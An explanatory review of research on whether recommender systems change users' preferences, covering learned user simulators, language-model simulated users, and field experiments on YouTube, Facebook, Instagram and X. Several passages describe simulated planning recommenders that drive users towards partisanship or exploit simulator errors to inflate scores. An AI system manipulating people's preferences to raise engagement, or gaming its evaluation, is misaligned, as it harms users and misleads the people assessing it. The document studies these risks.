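In symbols, the prediction in step 2 is

P(x | s, h) = Σ P(x | u, s) P(u | h)

where x is the item, s the new slate, h the history and u a possible set of preferences, and the sum runs over all u. Training uses only slates and choices, so the method could in principle run on a real platform's logs.

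The simulator forecasts how a new policy would affect a user by repeating a loop. The transformer produces a belief from the history, the new policy picks a slate, and the simulator draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they were real. Carroll and colleagues run the simulation many times and average the results.

The averaging also helps to distinguish learning about a user's preferences from changing them. In the football example, the prediction rises to 68% after a click and falls to 32% without one. Each outcome is equally likely for a new user, so the average stays at 50%. If football clips made people keener on football, the average would rise. This works only if the model has learned the right probabilities.

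### Estimating who the user would have been

Forecasting a user's future preferences misses any change that earlier recommenders have already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a counterfactual estimate of what the same user's preferences would be if a different policy had served them from the start. Logs don't contain this information, so they train two more networks.

One network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. It learns by predicting the user's first choice from the slates and choices that followed. A correction then adds the evidence from the first choice itself. The other network uses this estimate to predict how the user's preferences develop, and it learns by reconstructing the choices the user made. The simulator can then start from the estimated initial preferences and run the forecasting loop under the alternative policy.

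Penalised training requires this estimate at every step to calculate the natural-shift baseline. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender always shows the whole catalogue in equal proportions, so they trained the network to output the resulting preferences directly, without simulating individual choices.

The counterfactual version recovers the user's initial preferences but not the rest of their initial state, such as what they expected to find in the feed. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate than the forward version's. Carroll and colleagues attribute this partly to this missing information and partly to having to predict the effects of a policy absent from the training data.

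### Why clicks alone do not reveal preferences

The method depends on knowing the choice model. Suppose a slate contains equal amounts of football and cooking, and the user picks football 73% of the time. Under the conditional logit, that probability is

1/(1 + e^(−βg))

where g is how much more the user values football than cooking, and β is how reliably they pick what they value. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits the data, but so does a gap of 0.25 with β = 4. If the user later picks football 98% of the time, the product βg has risen from 1 to 4. Perhaps the gap has grown from 0.25 to 1, which would be a preference shift. Or perhaps the gap was 1 all along and the user has become more consistent, with β rising from 1 to 4. Someone who had only the clicks could not tell which had happened.

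This ambiguity matters for Russell's worry that recommenders make people more predictable. In the simulation used for the four-policy comparison, users choose more reliably in some regions of preference space than in others. A designer who assumed a constant β would mistake some of that extra consistency for stronger preferences.

Some statistical methods estimate hidden states and the choice rule together. Carroll and colleagues rejected the standard one because it assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions. They expect neither assumption to hold for real people. Designers could avoid the problem by predicting behaviour alone, but they would have no estimate of preferences to use in the penalty.

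Carroll and colleagues also tested a choice model with the wrong values of β. The estimates were still close to the best achievable, although larger errors in β made them worse. Correcting the choice model improved predictions of held-out choices, so designers could choose between candidate models by comparing how well they predict those choices. This check fails when two explanations predict the same choices, as in the football example.

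### Estimated scores and true scores

Carroll and colleagues trained the model on 7,500 simulated trajectories of ten steps each and validated it on another 2,500. In half of the 10,000 trajectories, the recommender picked slates at random from a set with different themes. In the other half, it showed the whole catalogue evenly 80% of the time and a random themed slate otherwise. On held-out trajectories, the model estimated users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules.

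Carroll and colleagues then trained planners entirely on the learned model. They could compare the score the model predicted for each planner with its true score, the one it earned with the original users, because those users were simulated.

| | Unpenalised planner, true | Unpenalised planner, estimated | Penalised planner, true | Penalised planner, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
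| Value under initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Value under natural-shift preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

(The published sums differ from the totals of the three figures above them by up to 0.03.)

The model correctly ranked the penalised planner above the harmful, unpenalised one, so a designer who relied on it would have chosen the better policy. But it estimated the unpenalised planner's score at more than twice the true value, and understated the gap between the two planners by about a third.

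Nearly 90% of the error for the unpenalised planner comes from the natural-shift term. The true value is negative, meaning that users shown random slates would have disliked this content. The model's estimate is positive, as if they would have come to like some of it anyway, so it counted part of an induced shift as natural. Its engagement estimate was off by less than 2%, and a company that checked the simulator only against engagement would have found it very accurate.

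Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the relative order of the policies, but this holds only within each training method, not across all four planners they scored. The penalised planner trained on the original users had a true score of 16.05, against 15.52 for the one trained on the model. The model's estimates put them in the opposite order, at 14.87 and 15.15. The estimated difference is small, but it favours the planner trained on the model.

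The test didn't include any myopic policies, so it doesn't show whether the model could rank a planner against a myopic policy. In the four-policy comparison, the unpenalised planner's true score was about 3.4 points below that of the unpenalised myopic policy. The model overestimated the scores of its two unpenalised planners by 2.6 and 3.8 points. Errors of that size could hide the gap, unless the model also overestimated the myopic policy's score by a similar amount.

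The true scores also come from a simulation with hand-written rules, so the test shows that a network can learn one set of invented rules from data that covers them well. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to have more complex dynamics, which might take far more data, and more varied data, to learn.

### Why planning puts more strain on a simulator

A myopic policy only needs to predict what the user will click now. If that prediction is wrong, the user's real response is available immediately and can be used to correct the next one. A planner also needs to predict later steps, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones.

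Small errors in a simulator can build up. Suppose a user has a 0.40 chance of clicking on left-wing articles, and showing more of them has no effect, but the simulator has wrongly learned that each showing raises the chance by 2%. It predicts a chance of 0.408 after one showing, which is close enough for most purposes, but about 0.72 after 30. A planner could base its whole strategy on the mistaken growth rate, which a myopic policy never uses.

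Optimisation adds to the problem by favouring options whose value the simulator overestimates. If six options are equally good and the simulator's errors are random and independent, the option with the highest estimate will look about 1.3 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 options, it will look about 2.5 standard deviations better. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a myopic policy picks from six slates at each step, while a planner is in effect choosing from about 60 million ten-step sequences. Many of those sequences share the same errors, so the overestimate is smaller than that number suggests, but the planner still has far more chances to select one whose value is overestimated.

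The engagement results fit this explanation. When tested in the learned model, the unpenalised planner trained on that model earned more engagement than the one trained on the original users (6.49 against 5.58). When tested with the original users, it earned less (6.40 against 7.49). Training had partly fitted the policy to the learned model instead of to the users it simulated.

A planner can also lead users into states that the data hardly cover. The training data came mostly from random recommendations, so the model had fewer examples from the region near 270°, where the unpenalised planner drove users. Carroll and colleagues warn that their estimates can be less accurate when a new policy produces histories very different from those in the data. They hope that logs from real platforms, collected under many policies, will reduce the problem. That may be optimistic, since a platform's past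 policies may all have ranked items by predicted engagement.

The penalty may make the model's estimates more accurate, because it favours policies that keep users near preferences that random recommendations cover well. The estimates for the two penalised planners were within 1.2 of the true sums, much closer than those for the unpenalised planners. A penalised planner may therefore be easier to evaluate before launch as well as less harmful, but four policies in one simulated world are weak evidence for this.

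Forecasting how a myopic policy will change its users also requires running a simulator for many steps, so errors build up. But a myopic policy is not rewarded during training for later outcomes in the simulator, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in how simulated users change.

### Language models as users

*Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a simulator based on a language model as a rule that takes a user's memory M and a list of items L, combines them in a prompt, and gives a probability for each possible action:

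P(aᵢ | M, L)

where aᵢ means interacting with item i. The memory contains the user's profile and past interactions. A user of this kind changes only when something changes the memory.

RecAgent and Agent4Rec are early examples of user simulators based on large language models. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) says that such systems add a profile, a memory and a reflection mechanism, but that developers still design them mainly to imitate actions such as clicks. New memories can change what a simulated user picks next, even if the description of their tastes stays the same. *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) criticises existing simulators for relying on static profiles produced in a single step. It also lists an open challenge, which is to simulate realistic interaction over many rounds in which the user and the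 recommender change each other.

Some newer simulators do update the user's profile. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites DyTA4Rec, which revises profiles as users' behaviour changes. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model first describes each user's interests, habits and motives from their real history. The simulated user then picks items over many cycles, with a short-term memory of recent choices and the reasons for them. The profile changes only at intervals, when a reflection step updates it.

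Preferences in that simulation can change in response to recommendations, but how far and in which direction depends on the language model. The rule for these changes is implicit in the model's training, so researchers can't inspect it or vary its constants as they could with a hand-written rule. A different model or prompt might also produce different dynamics. If simulated users narrow their interests after seeing the same topic repeatedly, the model could be reproducing how people behave or what the many articles about filter bubbles in its training data claim.

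### How researchers check language-model users

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, suggests comparing simulators partly by fidelity, which includes matching both the distribution of real users' behaviour and their causal responses. Most checks concern the distribution, but a simulator could match real click rates exactly and still wrongly predict how a month of different recommendations would change them.

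*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks its simulated users more thoroughly than most papers do. It places them in a realistic daily context and compares their choices with real interactions, and the simulated results with past live tests of food recommendations. It also has GPT-4o, a language model, rate how human the users seem, and compares the rankings with people's judgements. If the simulator passes these checks, that would support using it to choose between versions of a food app. A study of induced shifts most needs simulated users whose preferences can change lastingly. The paper acknowledges that this is among the components that may have to be added for longer-running uses, such as continuous media feeds.

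*SR-Agent* cites work by Yoon and colleagues showing that language models consistently behave differently from people when they simulate users asking for recommendations in conversation. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, by researchers at Kuaishou and several universities, criticizes common simulators for modeling preferences opaquely and offering no way to evaluate their accuracy.

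*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in simulated users that could badly mislead a planner. Designers often give a simulated user separate traits for tastes and activity, meaning how long the user tends to browse. The two should be independent, but Kim and colleagues found that highly active users interacted with items that didn't match their tastes to keep browsing. Their satisfaction scores also rose as they viewed more pages, despite the poor matches. A planner rewarded for long sessions could learn that poor recommendations do no harm. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by restating each user's own standard of quality to the simulator on every page.

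### Language-model users compared with three months of real behaviour

The most detailed comparison of simulated users with real people is OmniBehavior, a benchmark introduced in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 Kuaishou users between September and November 2025, including video viewing, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches. In each of its 6,000 tasks, a language model receives a user's profile, history and current situation, and must predict what the user did next.

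The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, while three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The model was nearly as good as the annotators at predicting how long people watched videos (64.19 against 68.83), but much worse than them at predicting yes-or-no actions such as likes and follows (33.05 against 50.21). The annotators didn't know the users and worked from long records, so their score is not an upper limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Chen and colleagues consider it plausible that later systems will match or surpass the annotators.

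The models consistently simulated users who were too positive. Real users responded positively in fewer than 10% of cases, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%. Simulated customers were also more polite and less angry than real ones. A planner trained on such users would underestimate the risk of driving people away, which is the risk that makes planning valuable in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model.

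Simulated users also resembled each other too much. Chen and colleagues divided how much one person's behaviour varies by how much people differ from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7–0.87 for simulated ones, so simulated individuals were much harder to tell apart. A simulator that makes everyone close to average may miss harmful preference shifts if they are concentrated in a minority, for example if a recommender radicalises one user in fifty.

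Evidence about long periods is scarcer. For 66 users with very long records, increasing the amount of history a model could use from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) produced no consistent improvement. Yet when Chen and colleagues traced 180 important actions people took, such as purchases, they found that over 60% depended on something that had happened more than three days earlier.

They also measured how much the topics a person engages with change from one day to the next, where 0 means the same topics and 1 means no overlap. Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17. The synthetic users came from LoCoMo, a dataset of invented long-running conversations, so the result does not show that RecAgent or Agent4Rec users are equally rigid. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preferences have changed. Suppose a person with fixed tastes watches football and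 news on Monday, then football and cooking on Tuesday. The two days share one topic out of three, which gives a score of 0.67.

The OmniBehavior benchmark gives the model the user's real history for every prediction, so a mistake in one prediction does not affect the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't capture the feedback loop between user and recommender. When a planner trains on simulated users, each user's history soon consists mostly of earlier simulated choices. If the simulated users were too enthusiastic in those choices, that bias can carry over into later ones. The benchmark's scores therefore probably overstate how well language-model users would work for planning.

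## What experiments on real users show

Experiments on people don't rely on a simulator's assumptions, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. Consumption is what someone sees, clicks or watches. An attitude is the view they express on an issue, usually in a survey. A preference is what they would choose from a given set of options. Consumption can change while preferences stay the same. For example, someone will probably watch more football if offered three football clips and one cooking clip than if offered two of each.

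To show that recommendations change users' preferences, researchers would have to give two groups different recommendations, then offer both the same choices and find that they choose differently. Large field experiments have mostly measured consumption and attitudes instead.

### Displayed ratings in the laboratory

The most controlled evidence that recommendations affect what people say they like comes from laboratory experiments. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments on how a system's predicted ratings influence people's own ratings. In the first two, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the predictions they had seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt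 and colleagues (2019) write that online recommendations also significantly influence consumers' economic behaviour.

Anchoring can distort a recommender's data even if the person's tastes never change. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but sees a predicted rating of 4 and gives it 3.5. The system records an error of 0.5 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. It then learns from a rating it helped to produce.

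It is less clear that anchoring changes preferences. The prediction may have made viewers enjoy the programme more, or they may have enjoyed it no more than they otherwise would have but given it a higher rating. A rating collected straight after viewing also can't show whether the effect lasts until the next choice. Unlike the systems in these experiments, the simulated recommenders in earlier sections influence people by choosing which items they see, without displaying a score. The laboratory results therefore support only the claim that a recommendation can change how much a person says they like an item, at least briefly.

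### What deployed recommenders show people

Researchers outside the platforms can study a deployed recommender by sending it automated accounts, or bots, and recording what it recommends. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared such accounts with real people. They took viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and did the following for each of 125 users:

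1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot.
2. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos in the history.
3. The other three relied on recommendations for their next 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

Of the 125 users, 93 came from a group that watched mostly far-right content, and 32 watched almost entirely centrist content. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a user's history.

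In a second experiment, bots that had copied far-right viewers switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

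This is good evidence about what YouTube recommended to a given kind of viewer in early 2023, but poor evidence about whether YouTube changes viewers. Bots have no tastes to change, and the comparison assumes each user's history reflects their own preferences. If recommendations had turned someone towards far-right videos in 2020, that person would enter the study as a far-right viewer, and the recommender would look moderate by comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and they say their findings apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

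Recommendations may differ between platforms. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots leaned Republican. Audits that use bots can show that a feed is slanted, but measuring how the slant affects users requires an experiment on people.

### Changed feeds and mostly unchanged attitudes

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. One group got slanted sets, in which three videos took the same side as the video just watched and one took the other side. The other group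 got two videos from each side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched, as expected. Liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. But people picking at random from the slanted sets would also have shifted by about 12 points. The change in the videos on offer is therefore enough to explain the change in viewing, and the experiments give no sign that participants had come to want more one-sided content.

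Attitudes barely moved. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and had enough participants to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. They found only two significant effects of slanted recommendations, both in the same minimum-wage experiment:

- Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative than those with balanced recommendations.
- Moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

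The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, which holds that recommenders radicalise people by serving ever more extreme content. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence affected attitudes no more than the constant one, although moderates' attitudes did depend on which side's videos they saw. Liu's team also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. The team surveyed people right after viewing in all four experiments, so it could not tell whether the few shifts it found would last.

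*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer experiment, which covered 23,377 Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 US election, the treated group saw less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

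The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. They ran their surveys while the treatment was in place, so they didn't measure what happened afterwards.

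The treated users saw fewer like-minded posts but engaged with a larger share of those they did see. This suggests that three months of seeing less of this content did not reduce their taste for it. However, Facebook had moved like-minded posts down the feed, so the share may have been larger only because the posts that still reached people were the most appealing.

Other experiments from the same election produced a similar pattern. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there. They also saw less uncivil content on Facebook. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*,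 neither this change nor, in another experiment, reducing reshared content altered political attitudes. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from YouTube, in an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent users. Nudging the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news led people to watch more of it, but nudging the users themselves did not. The extra news had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

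Kasirzadeh and Evans built a backlash into their simulation, and the simulated planner exploited it: left- and right-wing users became more partisan whenever they saw the other side's articles. Nyhan's treated group saw somewhat more content from the other side and became no more extreme. The increase in exposure was modest, so the experiment doesn't rule out a backlash, but it doesn't support one as strong and regular as the simulation assumed.

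### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, is the main exception. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which also included posts from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

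The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
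| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithmic feed on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation, but switching it off had no significant effects. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined attitudes would have moved by about −0.12. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

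Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm gave more prominence to conservative posts and political activists, and less to traditional news media. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow these accounts and keep seeing their posts.

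To check this, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This is better evidence of a lasting change in the user than most feed data, because a chronological feed depends on which accounts the user chooses to follow, while a ranked feed also depends on the system's estimate of the user.

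Even so, following a new account doesn't prove that preferences have shifted. Someone with fixed tastes could follow an account they might never have found without the algorithm. The attitude changes are harder to explain this way, but Gauthier and colleagues measured them while participants were still on their assigned feeds. Nobody switched back and was surveyed again, so the experiment doesn't show how long the new attitudes last without the assigned feed.

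The results also may not apply to other users or platforms. People who had chosen the chronological feed could have been easier to influence than everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, and depended on what X chose to promote at the time.

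Two other kinds of experiment suggest that feeds can also affect polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study that used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down. The re-ranking influenced affective polarisation, whereas switching the whole algorithm on did not. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation removes everything on the platform, including posts from friends, so this result is weak evidence about the recommender specifically.

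### Slow shifts, and shifts that cancel out

An experiment that finds no effect over a few weeks can miss one that builds slowly. Nyhan's team ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more after three months. An effect just below that limit would reach almost half a standard deviation in a year if it kept growing at the same rate. The X study found effects on policy priorities and on attitudes to the Trump investigations. Nyhan's experiment could have missed effects of that size, though the two teams measured different attitudes.

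There is no good reason, however, to assume that the effects grow steadily. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers behind the X study, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects were small by the usual conventions. But she added that they appeared after just seven weeks, while people have been using algorithmic feeds for years. The long-run effect could be much larger, or people could move to a new position within weeks and stay there. In the mathematical models of drift, Mia's taste for football rose fastest at the start and then levelled off. Some attitudes may also change more slowly than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deep political identities might take much longer than several weeks to shift.

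Most participants had also used recommenders for years before the experiments began. If recommenders had already changed them, a few weeks or months with a different feed might not change them back. The null results on Facebook and Instagram come from reducing or removing part of the ranking, so they could mean that the recommender never had any effect or that its effect is hard to undo.

Averages can hide changes too. If a recommender moves half its users 0.3 standard deviations to the left and the other half 0.3 to the right, the average effect is zero. If the direction is unrelated to where each person started, the spread of opinions grows by about 4%, so researchers could detect the change by comparing spreads. If left-wing users move left and right-wing users move right, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, researchers can detect the change with a measure of extremity. Nyhan and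 colleagues used such a measure, and Liu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. It is therefore unlikely that opposite shifts on the left and right cancelled out and hid this best-known form of polarisation in either study.

Effects on a small group of susceptible users are harder to detect. If a recommender moves one user in fifty by a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average changes by 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the limit in the Facebook study. Researchers can look for differences between groups they think of in advance, and Nyhan's team found none by ideology, political sophistication or digital literacy. But the susceptible users may have nothing in common that a survey would record. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out such a group. On a platform with 200 million users, one in fifty would be 4 million people.

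### The sceptics' case

Sceptics made their main arguments before most of these experiments were published. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence for Russell's claim that click-maximising algorithms make users more predictable. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, and zdgroff expected any gain from it to be tiny compared with the noise in the data and with the gain from showing people what they already like.

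In the backlash simulation, whether provoking a user is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the effect. The earlier calculation assumed that one right-wing article raised a strong-left user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by a tenth, and the planner recovered its loss after eight more recommendations. If the article raised that chance by only a hundredth, from 0.40 to 0.404, recovery would take 75 recommendations, far more than the episode contained. Even with an unlimited horizon and a permanent effect, provoking the user would be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.987. The learner would also have to detect a change of 0.004 in a click rate.

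Another participant in the same discussion, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. A myopic recommender would do the same. The participant asked whether training would have selected a different model if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people became, and guessed that it would not. This question is close to the test for exploitation that Kasirzadeh and Evans later proposed.

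Others in the discussion were less sceptical. One replied that if people's preferences are malleable and recommenders are capable enough to detect this, there is strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell describes. Another noted that Facebook had used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, which gave the system at least a theoretical incentive to change users. But the Facebook paper did not make clear whether a myopic method would have worked just as well.

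The later experiments support the sceptics on several points. YouTube's recommendations did not become steadily more extreme, and slanted feeds had little or no short-term effect on most attitudes. The X study counts against the broader view that deployed algorithms have no effect on opinions, but it doesn't support Russell's explanation. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and popular posts, and people's opinions moved towards what they saw, which could happen without planning. Most deployed recommenders are close to myopic, so even if today's platforms had no effect on users, we could infer little about what a planning recommender would do.

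### Testing the planning horizon on people

None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned real users to a myopic or a planning policy and then measured their preferences. The live tests at YouTube and Spotify compared immediate with long-term objectives but measured only viewing and listening. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X measured attitudes but didn't vary the planning horizon. A chronological feed can't substitute for a myopic recommender, because it doesn't predict engagement.

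A direct test could combine the two designs:

1. Randomly assign users to two recommenders with the same data and the same measure of engagement, one with γ = 0 and one with a longer horizon.
2. Run both for several months.
3. Show everyone the same slates for a while, chosen by neither recommender, and compare what the two groups pick.

The last step separates a change in the user from a change in the options. It resembles an experiment zdgroff suggested, which would expose only one of two groups to a recommender, then put both in the same environment and check whether the exposed group had become more predictable. zdgroff noted that people might still choose differently because they had learned something, even if their preferences had not changed. The X study has the same problem. Describing every option to both groups beforehand would reduce it.

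A difference between the groups would show that the horizon matters, but not that the planner had exploited its influence. To test for that, reallyeli suggested giving the algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but which makes those who do more polarised. Topics A and B in the four-step example pose the same kind of choice. A myopic policy has no reason to pick the second item. If a planner regularly picked it, but stopped when retrained on data in which the item had no later effect, that would be strong evidence that the planner was choosing items in order to change people.

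Such a test would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.02, it would need about 39,000 per group. Liu and colleagues report that their samples were already close to the largest they could recruit for such time-consuming studies.

Platforms have the users, the algorithms and the records. zdgroff suspected that an outside experiment would find nothing, and said that such a result would be interesting only if the researchers had access to one of the platforms' algorithms and data on a similar scale. The 2020 election project shows that access is possible. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics who had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

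Ethics also limits these experiments. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and Liu's team avoided topics such as vaccine scepticism and white nationalism. Researchers who suspect that planning recommenders manipulate people could not easily justify building one to find out. But some platforms already test long-horizon recommenders against myopic ones for commercial reasons. They could add a period in which both groups see identical slates, and a survey at the end, without exposing users to a recommender they would not have used anyway.
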